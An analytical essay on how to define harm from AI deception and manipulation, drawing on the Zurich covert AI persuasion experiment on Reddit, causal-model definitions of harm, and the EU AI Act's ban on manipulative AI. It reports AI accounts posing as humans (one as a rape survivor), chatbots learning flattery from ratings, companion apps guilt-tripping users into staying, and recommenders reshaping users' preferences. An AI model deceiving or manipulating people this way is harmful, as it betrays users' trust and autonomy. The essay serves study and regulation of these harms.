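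If being deceived is itself a harm, then there are an enormous number of harms. One of the AI comments that Jaidka and Ahmed reprint praises the seasoning of Costco's chicken. A reader who pictured a human shopper was mistaken, but it is hard to believe that this made their life worse. If it did, then misjudging a pseudonym or a flattering profile photograph would also make a person's life worse. Nagel's example is also persuasive partly because the traitors are friends, and most people on Reddit expect much less from strangers.

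The best reply is that false beliefs matter in proportion to what the person was relying on. In February 2025 the account that posed as a survivor of statutory rape commented on a post about sexual violence against men. If a reader with a similar history took comfort from the comment, or answered with something he had never told anyone, his false belief would be about what made the exchange valuable to him. His position would then be quite close to that of Nagel's betrayed man, whereas nothing of comparable importance depends on the chicken.

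This makes the view more plausible and much harder to apply. An outsider can count accounts and comments, but has to ask each user what they cared about in order to count the harms. Asking would also reveal the deception to anyone who had never learned of it.

### Harm only when something later goes worse

A simpler view, the most basic comparative account of harm, is that a deception harms you only if your life later goes worse than it would have without it. Some of the AI comments were about pit bulls, and some were about living with your parents to save on housing. If a comment persuaded a user to adopt a dog that then bit them, the researchers harmed that user. If a comment persuaded another user to move back home and they saved a year's rent, the researchers benefited them. On this view, the deception probably neither harmed nor benefited most of the people who received replies.

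This view is appealing because someone can check it. It also matches the position of the researchers, who, according to the commission's letter, felt that the bot "did little harm".

The one measurable change for the worse was that people were upset. Users called the experiment "violating" and "very disturbing". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, pointed to the reactions under the moderators' post as evidence that the experiment had "resulted in harm". But the distress began when the moderators told people the truth, so counting only distress would again give deceivers a reason to keep quiet. In their eventual apology, the researchers regretted "the discomfort that the study may have caused", which addresses how users felt afterwards but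 not what the researchers had done to them.

Someone who holds the comparative view can answer that the deception caused the distress, even though users felt it only after the announcement, just as a burglary causes distress that the owner feels only on coming home. They can add that the moderators were right to speak because users had a right to know. Both points are sound, but the second relies on a right that people have whether or not its violation makes them worse off, which is what Ripstein says about the house.

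The forum itself may also suffer later damage. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they did not. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that research ethics may miss harms to communities because it focuses on individual consent. This is systemic harm, though it might be easier to trace here than usual. Researchers could compare the number of posts, replies and deltas before and after 26 April 2025 with those on similar forums, but they would have to separate the effect of this experiment from the general spread of AI text online.

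### What a law would have to prove

Whether deception is a harm in itself or only when it causes injury affects what a deceived person has to prove. Under the common law of England and the United States, an owner can sue a trespasser without proving any damage to the land. The law treats the entry itself as the wrong, and a court may award a token sum. Someone who sues for deceit has to show that they relied on the falsehood and lost something as a result. A user of r/changemyview would need to show only that an account deceived them if covert AI persuasion resembles trespass, but would also have to show reliance and loss if it resembles deceit.

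Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement is an offence if the speaker intends to gain by it or to cause a loss, even if nobody loses anything. However, the Act counts only gains and losses of money or other property, and the researchers were seeking deltas, which Reddit users in the forum awarded to comments that changed their views.

Data protection law fits part of the case better, because it restricts the use of personal information and can be breached without any later damage. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that reports of the profiling pointed to possible violations, though she had not opened a formal investigation at that point. A regulator could therefore object to guessing a user's ethnicity and politics without first deciding whether the guess harmed the user. The law is harder to apply to the invented rape survivor, because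 telling a false story about yourself need not involve anyone else's data.

Followers of Mill can also accept more of these laws than Ripstein's example suggests. In "The Wrongness of Rape" (2000), John Gardner and Stephen Shute argue that a law can satisfy the harm principle even when a particular offence hurts nobody, if permitting such conduct would lead to harm. Everyone would be less secure at home if harmless napping in strangers' beds were legal. Similarly, legislators might forbid undisclosed AI accounts because a forum full of them would be useless for learning from other people. They would need evidence that the practice as a whole would lead to harm, but prosecutors would not have to prove damage in each case. This seems the most practical way to protect people from deceptions they are unlikely to notice.

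Taken literally, a law that forbade deception without requiring proof of damage would also prohibit ghostwriting, pseudonyms and surprise parties, so lawmakers would need another way to exclude trivial cases. A narrow duty, such as labelling automated accounts, is easier to enforce than a general ban on misleading people. Courts also use damage to decide how much a defendant should pay. Without proof of damage, they would have little basis for treating the comment about chicken differently from the comment about rape.

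### Why research ethics asks for consent

Research ethics already treats people's rights separately from their injuries. The Belmont Report (1979), the basis of the American rules on research with human subjects, lists respect for persons and beneficence as separate principles. Beneficence covers weighing risks against benefits. Informed consent comes under respect for persons, because people are entitled to decide what they take part in. They may refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking AI or not wanting to help a particular researcher. A scientist who doesn't ask for consent because the study seems harmless takes that choice away from them, even if the scientist is right about the risks.

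The moderators objected to the deception itself, so the university's remark about minimal trauma did little to satisfy them. They wrote that even a well-designed study conducted in this way would be unethical. For the same reason, several scholars compared the experiment to one in which Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week in 2012 to see whether more or less cheerful content changed what they posted. That study drew considerable criticism even though the effect it found was small.

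The researchers answered that "an unaware setting was necessary", since people who know they may be talking to AI do not behave as they would towards a real propagandist. This is a reasonable scientific concern. The American regulations, which did not govern this study, let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. But the board must also find that the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. Low risk alone is therefore not enough. A board that applied these conditions to the Zurich plan would have had to ask about the profiling and the forum's rules, even if it was confident that nobody would suffer trauma.

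Researchers can also hide a good deal from people who have agreed to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters access to a chatbot. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. All the participants gave informed consent, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, but it did not have to name the topic. After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

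In one respect these participants knew less than the Reddit users, who at least knew that every reply was meant to change their mind. But unlike the Reddit users, they could refuse to take part. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that this has a scientific drawback, because people who know they are in a study may be more guarded. Their design also could not have answered the Zurich researchers' question of how well AI passes for human among strangers. Still, it weakens the claim that realistic research on covert persuasion requires unwitting subjects.

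A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok, proposed something similar for forums. Researchers could ask members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research, without saying when or about what. The commenter expected most members to refuse. Moderators can also give permission, and those of r/changemyview say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. Their permission would have dealt with the broken rules, though it is doubtful that a few volunteers can consent on behalf of almost four million people.

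Some studies without consent are more objectionable than others. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers used automated accounts to give Reddit users awards, and presented some of the accounts as human. They did not ask for consent, and they planned to debrief people through a single public post, which many recipients will presumably never see. The deception concerned who had sent a small gift and why. An ethics board could reasonably waive consent for that but not for a fabricated rape survivor, because the second deception relies on far more of a person's trust, whether or not either one leaves them worse off.

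## Mathematical definitions of harm for AI systems

Software that has to pick one reply out of thousands needs a measure of harm it can calculate, whereas an ethics board can discuss why a fabricated rape survivor is worse than a misleading award. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed what they call the first formal definition of harm using causal models, so that a system could estimate the harm of an action before taking it.

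They built on the comparative account from the previous section, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an action harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off overall without it. This is hard to compute because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, so a system has to infer it from a causal model.

### The formula

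"Without it" is vague, since many things could have happened instead. Richens and colleagues therefore require whoever applies the definition to name a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. What would have happened under the default is the baseline. The harm of an action is then

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y₀ = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

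where Σ adds up the results for every possible outcome y′. The last column below applies the symbols to the savings error from the first section.

| Symbol | Meaning | Savings example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm | The customer's expected loss |
| a | The action taken | The assistant says withdrawal is free |
| a₀ | The default action | The assistant gives the correct terms |
| x | Circumstances the action cannot change | The customer's need for cash |
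| y | What actually happened | The customer withdrew money and paid $20 |
| Y₀ | The outcome under the default action | What a correctly informed customer would have done |
| y′ | One possible value of Y₀ | The customer leaves the money alone |
| P | Probability, given what actually happened | 90% for leaving the money alone |
| U | Utility, a number for how good things are for the person | Money |
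| M | The causal model behind the probabilities | How customers respond to advice |

With these invented numbers, the harm is 0.9 × $20 = $18. The remaining 10% is the chance that the customer needed cash and would have paid the charge anyway.

The "max" term replaces negative losses with zero, so cases where the person did better than under the default don't cancel the harm. A matching formula counts those cases as benefit. To judge an action in advance, the system averages the harm over the action's possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

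### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Of 100 patients on the gentle treatment, 60 are cured and 20 of the other 40 recover unaided, so 80 survive, the same number as on the risky treatment.

Software that looked only at survival would be indifferent between them. Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically prefer the gentle one. Taking no treatment as the default, and counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the formula gives a reason:

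| Per 100 patients | Gentle treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Net gain over no treatment | 30 | 30 |

The expected harm is therefore 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.1 for the risky one.

The risky treatment kills people who are allergic to it, and the figure of 10 deaths depends on the example's assumption that the allergy is equally common among people who would have recovered untreated and people who would have died. The harm would be zero if the allergy occurred only in people whom the disease would have killed, and 0.2 if it occurred only in people who would have recovered. A randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Trials that recorded only survival would produce the same results for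 both treatments, so identifying the difference in harm requires knowing how each treatment works.

A trial of a chatbot would have the same problem. If researchers found that users and non-users held the same number of false beliefs on average, they still would not know whether the chatbot had no effect or had corrected thousands of people and misled thousands of others.

### Making a system avoid harm

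A system that maximises expected utility will accept any harm that comes with an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, so that the system maximises V = U − λh, where U is expected utility, h is expected harm and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the system avoids harm. With λ = 1, the gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7.

The idea was tested on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

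Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment and can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never makes this trade and instead shrinks or cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm strongly enough makes the trade, because market losses that would have happened anyway don't count as harm it caused.

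Richens and colleagues also prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only circumstances, actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even after retraining. This is a good reason to include causes in the calculation, though the proof does not show how often such environments occur in practice.

### When another chatbot would have told the same lie

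Suppose a customer asks one chatbot about the savings account and gets the false answer. If it had declined to answer, the customer would have asked a second chatbot and gotten the same false answer. The customer is no worse off than under the default, which is silence from the first chatbot, so the formula gives a harm of zero. If every chatbot on the market made the same mistake, the formula would give zero harm for each of them.

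Philosophers call it preemption when one event causes a harm that another event would otherwise have caused. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems to harm him even though he would have died anyway.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by letting the analyst exclude certain causal paths. Here the analyst would ignore the effect of the first chatbot's answer on whether the customer consults the second. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead build the solution into their definition of causation. Taking one action rather than another can cause an outcome if switching the action would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. In this case, the second chatbot said nothing to the customer. If that fact is held fixed,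 the customer would have avoided the false belief had the first chatbot also said nothing, so the first chatbot caused that belief.

Causing a bad outcome is only part of their definition. They also assign a default utility, the level of wellbeing against which to judge the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

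Strict harm is a narrower category, limited to harmful actions whose alternative would not have turned out even worse. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, would officially need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer can say that this was harm but not strict harm, since doing nothing would have injured Bob more. Bob can reply that the car should have alerted him, because he would have avoided both collisions. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The mathematics shows that they disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle the dispute.

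### Harm and failure to benefit

The simple comparative account also counts too much as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would say Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making "no gift" the default action. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Robin's wellbeing without the clubs.

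Either default can change with the circumstances. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, he has some claim to expect them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a waiter who gets no tip, which is plausibly a harm in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. A chatbot that fails to mention a tax rebate might harm someone who paid for tax advice, but merely fail to benefit someone who asked about the weather. The default depends on what people are entitled to expect, and Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about it.

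The two definitions also give different rates of harm. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures how far someone falls below the default utility or the outcome of the best alternative, whichever is lower. By this measure, the gentle treatment harms 16% of patients and the risky one 20%, compared with 0% and 10% under Richens and colleagues' definition. The 16% are patients who die on the gentle treatment but would have been cured by the risky one. The 20% matches the share of patients killed by the risky treatment, including those who would have died of the disease.

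Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call the gentle treatment less effective for that 16%, not harmful. This seems right for medicines, and the distinction matters even more for chatbots, because almost any answer could have been better for somebody. Comparing each answer with the best possible one would classify many mediocre answers as harmful unless the default utility were low.

Each group has found cases that are awkward for the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows standard practice and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction. If standard practice is the default action, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that "no treatment" is the better default here.

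In a counterexample that Beckers and colleagues give to their own definition, a thief steals money from Bob and a coworker later repays him in full. If the default is the amount Bob started with, he does not end up below it, so the theft is harmless under the definition. Misleading advice from a chatbot would also count as harmless if a friend later compensated the person it misled. This is a serious problem for a definition meant to support regulation, because a wrongdoer should not get credit when someone else repairs the damage.

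But the approach of Richens and colleagues also relies heavily on the analyst's judgment. They describe a thief who takes $1 from Bob before a better thief can take $2, and a bystander who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet the thief seems to harm Bob, while the bystander doesn't seem to harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get both answers by excluding a causal path in one case and including it in the other. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom unless there are principles for choosing which paths to include.

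### Replies and extensions since 2025

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparing options two at a time can produce a circular ranking. In their invented example, a sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

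At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that is worse than none by the same test.

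This is a strong objection to counting how many people an action harms, because a headcount gives saving a life the same weight as preventing a bout of nausea. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues, whose formula measures the size of each loss. Their formula also gives each option a single score if the default action stays the same, so the ranking cannot be circular. The risk of a circular ranking is greater when a developer compares each version of a chatbot only with the previous one and counts the users who do worse.

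Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. Researchers can measure this in an ordinary trial, but under this definition the gentle and risky treatments are again equally good. The ranking of treatments also depends on the value assigned to each outcome. The three tuberculosis options tie under one set of values, strong antibiotics rank first under another, and giving no treatment ranks first under a third.

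Other researchers have changed the baseline. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses two baselines, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A user is harmed if they are worse off than they would be in at least one of these worlds. For example, a lonely user might be better off with a companion that scolds them for saying goodbye than with no companion, but worse off than with one that lets them leave. The paper excludes failures to benefit from its definition of harm, though comparison with a better design seems to count many of them as harms.

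*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions at each step of a sequence. It estimates what share of people do worse under the action that is better on average, and how much they lose. This method could suit harms that build up over many conversations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses only an AI system's behaviour to derive limits on how much harm the system's internal model predicts from a decision. These limits might eventually help distinguish a system that misleads people by accident from one that expects to harm them.

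### When the system changes what the user wants

All these definitions need a utility function for the person affected, but manipulation can change that function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, also called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who does. The first two rows of the table give his ratings of each action, and the third applies the formula of Richens and colleagues with "show nothing" as the default.

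| | By Bob's old preferences | By Bob's new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Harm of showing them | 110 | 0 |

The harm is 10 − (−100) = 110 by Bob's old preferences. By his new ones, it is zero and he benefits by 200. Over three rounds, a system that maximised his ratings as he gave them would convert him, because they would total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 if it left him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have a similar incentive.

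Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, that makes it harder to justify always using the old preferences. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would judge Bob's case by his old preferences and Diana's by her new ones, but a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat both cases the same way.

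A system that serves people's old preferences can also keep them from changing. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues examine eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction. That protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

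Choosing a baseline is a further problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists harm as one of four features that a definition of manipulation might include, along with incentives, intent and covertness, and discusses the definition of Richens and colleagues as a way to measure harm. Comparing users with their earlier selves would treat every significant change as harm, including becoming better informed. Comparing them with how they would have changed without the system seems better, but "without" could mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People can also become more polarised on their own, and it is unclear why that outcome should be the standard.

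Experiments such as Google DeepMind's can test whether a chatbot changed someone's beliefs, but someone still has to decide whether the change was for the worse. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they want to be influenced, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of the result. This would help in Diana's case but less in Bob's, because the system produced his later approval.

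### Putting a value on truth and autonomy

The formula can add a dollar figure for the savings error to a risk register. If 50,000 customers each lose an expected $18, the harm is $900,000. The developer can compare that with the cost of a fix, and a critic can challenge the 90% estimate or the choice of default. But if utility measures only money, the formula assigns no harm to misled customers who paid no charge. It also gives no basis for valuing a true belief about the account at $5 rather than zero, though doing so for each of the 500,000 misled customers would add $2.5 million to the harm, more than the $900,000 in expected charges.

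Adding up the losses also requires a judgment about whether it matters who bears them. Beckers and colleagues point out that people would feel differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random and one that harmed 1,000 people from a single poor minority, even if the totals were equal.

Similarly, the lie does not harm the contented hotel customer if utility depends only on enjoying the stay. Richens and colleagues let utility depend on the action as well as the outcome, so an analyst could value a stay that began with a lie less than an identical stay that began honestly. In this way, the analyst could count even a wrong that leaves someone no worse off in any other way. But the analyst would have to decide that deception is bad before calculating anything.

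Autonomy is harder to include because it concerns how people acquire their preferences as well as whether they get what they prefer. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob can rate being shown conspiracy theories, but he cannot directly rate becoming someone who wants them. They suggest extending the model so that people can rate changes in their own preferences, which might better capture autonomy and whether an influence is legitimate.

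## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union (EU) has outlawed some manipulation by AI, and gives the protection of autonomy as one reason. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright, starting with manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers an AI system that impairs someone's autonomy only if the system also causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", which the Act does not define.

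The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest account of what the ban covers. The Commission, the EU's executive, wrote them for regulators and companies. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret the AI Act differently.

### Four conditions

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all four of these conditions hold:

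1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect of these techniques is to distort behaviour materially. They appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

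The first condition is usually easy to meet. It covers providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally.

A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The European Commission adds that people may notice an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it. So a tired user who keeps talking to a companion chatbot because its reproachful messages make them feel guilty could be a victim of manipulation, even if they recognize that the messages are meant to keep them there.

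The third condition applies a comparative test to decisions instead of wellbeing. A regulator has to work out what people would have done without the technique, usually by considering an average member of the group the system targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the regulator can consider particular individuals instead. Because the wording requires a decision, the ban probably doesn't cover someone who believes a falsehood but never acts on it. This reading would exclude most of the misled customers in the savings example.

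The ban requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the changed behaviour, and another between that behaviour and the harm, which need not have happened yet. The European Commission also wants regulators to ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Harm from outside causes does not count, for example when a user becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the company could not have known about. This gives makers of companion apps an obvious defence, since a user in distress will often have other troubles too.

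### What counts as significant harm

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have banned, in this provision, only subliminal techniques that caused or were likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". The enacted text covers more techniques and replaces that phrase with "significant harm". Both York papers quote the draft. A reader who relies on it will wrongly conclude that financial losses don't count and will miss the requirement that the harm be significant.

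The European Commission lists four main types of harm: physical, psychological, financial and economic. Physical harm means injury, damage to health or damage to property, which is close to the engineering definition. Psychological harm covers adverse effects on mental health and emotional wellbeing. Financial and economic harm includes losing money or access to financial services, and economic instability.

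Regulators can consider five groups of factors to decide whether a harm is significant. The table applies them to the 50,000 customers who each paid a $20 charge because of the savings error.

| Factor | Savings error |
|---|---|
| Severity | Low, at $20 each |
| Context and cumulative effects | Worse for a customer who is already overdrawn |
| Scale and intensity | 50,000 people and $1 million in total |
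| Vulnerability of those affected | Higher if many customers are elderly or poor |
| Duration and reversibility | Short, if the bank refunds the charge |

The factors have no weights, so two regulators could reach different answers from the same table. The guidelines are also unclear about whether small losses add up. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also writes that individual effects should be "always material and significant in each case". If regulators follow that sentence, scale would matter only once each person's loss was significant, so no number of $20 charges would be enough. The formula of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, adds up small losses.

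The status of systemic harm is similarly uncertain. The European Commission tells regulators to consider indirect and systemic effects, and mentions polarisation and social inequality as possible harms to society. But it says these effects may compound the four main types of harm, which suggests they can make a case more serious but cannot establish one alone.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

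A chatbot trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter them, because flattery earns higher ratings. The European Commission holds that the ban can cover such a system even if no human intended the manipulation. In one of its examples, a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the provider breaks the law whatever it intended. The ban does not cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

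The Commission's reading is useful because it spares regulators from having to decide whether software has intentions, but it is open to challenge. The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the Commission takes "purposefully" to describe only the manipulative ones and to require no human purpose. A company facing a fine could argue that the word has its ordinary meaning. It could also quote the Commission's advice to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The Commission's best reply is that the Act covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting behaviour, though in the text this word describes the distortion, not the technique.

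The European Commission says that hallucinations, meaning false information that generative AI produces without its developer intending it, may not count as deceptive techniques. This exemption is most likely to apply if the provider has told users about the system's limitations, has built in safeguards, and does not intend the system for sensitive settings such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. Deployers must not use it in such settings either.

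The savings error would therefore probably not meet the ban's second condition, so the $20 charges would never be considered. The wrong painkiller dose might meet it, because it concerns health. The ban needs some exemption, since every current chatbot makes mistakes and could otherwise be outlawed. But a general warning that a chatbot can be wrong does little to help a customer who has no reason to doubt a particular answer.

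### Children, disabled people and people in poverty

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like Article 5(1)(a), it has four conditions, but two are easier to meet. A regulator has to show that the system exploits a vulnerability, not that it uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The requirements of material distortion of behaviour and significant harm remain, but the regulator does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups may already be less able to make such decisions or protect themselves.

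The Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult therefore has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

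The guidelines come closest to covering epistemic degradation in their passages on children. The European Commission lists reduced cognitive capacities and impaired learning among the possible results of addictive games and services. It also recommends caution where the evidence is uncertain, since a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for a child. A regulator could use these passages against an addictive app that left 12-year-olds less able to concentrate. They would be much less useful against a summarising tool that left adult students worse at judging arguments, because a tool can do that without manipulating anyone.

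### Autonomy as a reason but not a harm

The European Commission says both bans are meant to protect "individual autonomy and well-being". The third condition of Article 5(1)(a) also includes impaired decision-making. But harm to autonomy is not one of the four types of harm that can satisfy the fourth condition.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) requires both process harm, which lies in the way someone is influenced, and outcome harm, which results from that influence. It therefore does not cover a system that bypasses people's reasoning without leaving them ill, distressed or poorer, or one that bankrupts them through honest but bad advice.

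A lawyer might try to add harm to autonomy to the list, since the Commission describes the list as the "main" types of harm, not a complete set. But if any appreciable impairment of autonomy were a significant harm, every case that met the third condition would also meet the fourth, and courts tend to avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. The lawyer would have a better chance arguing that a lasting loss of autonomy, such as dependence on a chatbot that a user has repeatedly tried to leave, could be a significant harm even though a single distorted decision is not.

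The European Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot shows how much the ban depends on outcomes. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission concludes that it is not likely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. Many smokers would be grateful, like Diana with her AI trainer. Others would object to software influencing them below the level of awareness for any purpose. Elsewhere the Commission requires explicit consent for subliminal techniques in medical treatment, but it does not mention consent in this example.

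### A companion app and a misled voter

Suppose a man in his forties uses a companion app that reproaches him whenever he says goodbye. He stays an extra hour every night and renews a subscription he had meant to cancel. Or suppose a woman asks a chatbot sold as an election guide about a local candidate, and it falsely tells her that the candidate voted to close the hospital. She votes for a rival because of this answer and never learns that it was false. The rival loses by 9,000 votes.

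| Condition | Companion app | Election chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Banned type of technique | Probably, because it exploits guilt | Probably, because elections are a sensitive setting |
| Distorted decision | Probably, because he stays and renews | Yes, because she changes her vote |
| Significant harm | Depends on his health and finances | Probably not |

The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The first makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour, so it can fall under the ban. The second uses human-like features to make users more engaged, but it is lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The man's app lies somewhere between them. His extra hours come to 365 a year, or about nine full working weeks, but lost time is not on the list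 of harms, so a regulator would need evidence of something like insomnia, depression or debt.

The result would also depend on the baseline, and the guidelines do not specify whether to compare using the app with having no companion or with using a better-designed one. If the user were 14, the regulator could rely on Article 5(1)(b) and on the Commission's warning that human-like companions can hamper children's social development.

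The voter's case is harder to bring within the ban. She lost no money, her health is unaffected, and her vote did not change the result, so the only effect is on the vote itself. The ban would probably be just as hard to apply if the chatbot had told her the wrong date and she had missed the election. Most people would regard losing a vote as a serious loss, but it is neither an injury nor a financial loss.

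If the chatbot misled 20,000 people and changed who won, a regulator could argue that it harmed a group, and could point out that protecting democracy is one of the Act's aims. This argument would be reasonable, but it would conflict with the European Commission's description of significant harm, which refers to health and to financial or economic interests. Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, and a 2024 regulation restricts the targeting of political advertisements. An election chatbot on its own website might fall under neither law.

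### Consumer law needs no proof of harm

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling, has a much lower threshold than the AI Act. Regulators have to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. They do not have to show that anyone changed their behaviour or lost anything. The European Commission recommends using the Directive to interpret "material distortion" in the AI Act, but acknowledges that the Act adds a threshold of significant harm that consumer law lacks.

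Consumer law therefore protects the hotel customer from the first section better than the AI Act does. The assistant's false report about the remaining rooms could easily prompt an average customer to book at once. The hotel can be in breach even if the customer enjoyed the stay and paid a fair price. The companion app could also be in breach if its reproaches are likely to make users renew their subscriptions.

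But the Directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. It does not protect the voter, or the Reddit users whom researchers deceived without selling them anything. The AI Act covers any person in any setting, but its harm threshold excludes most minor cases. Neither law protects someone who is deceived outside a purchase and suffers no measurable loss.

### The ban on nudification apps

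Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude or sexual images. The European Parliament and Council added this ban, and one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission's original proposal did not include the nudification ban. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), traces it to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament adopted in March 2026.

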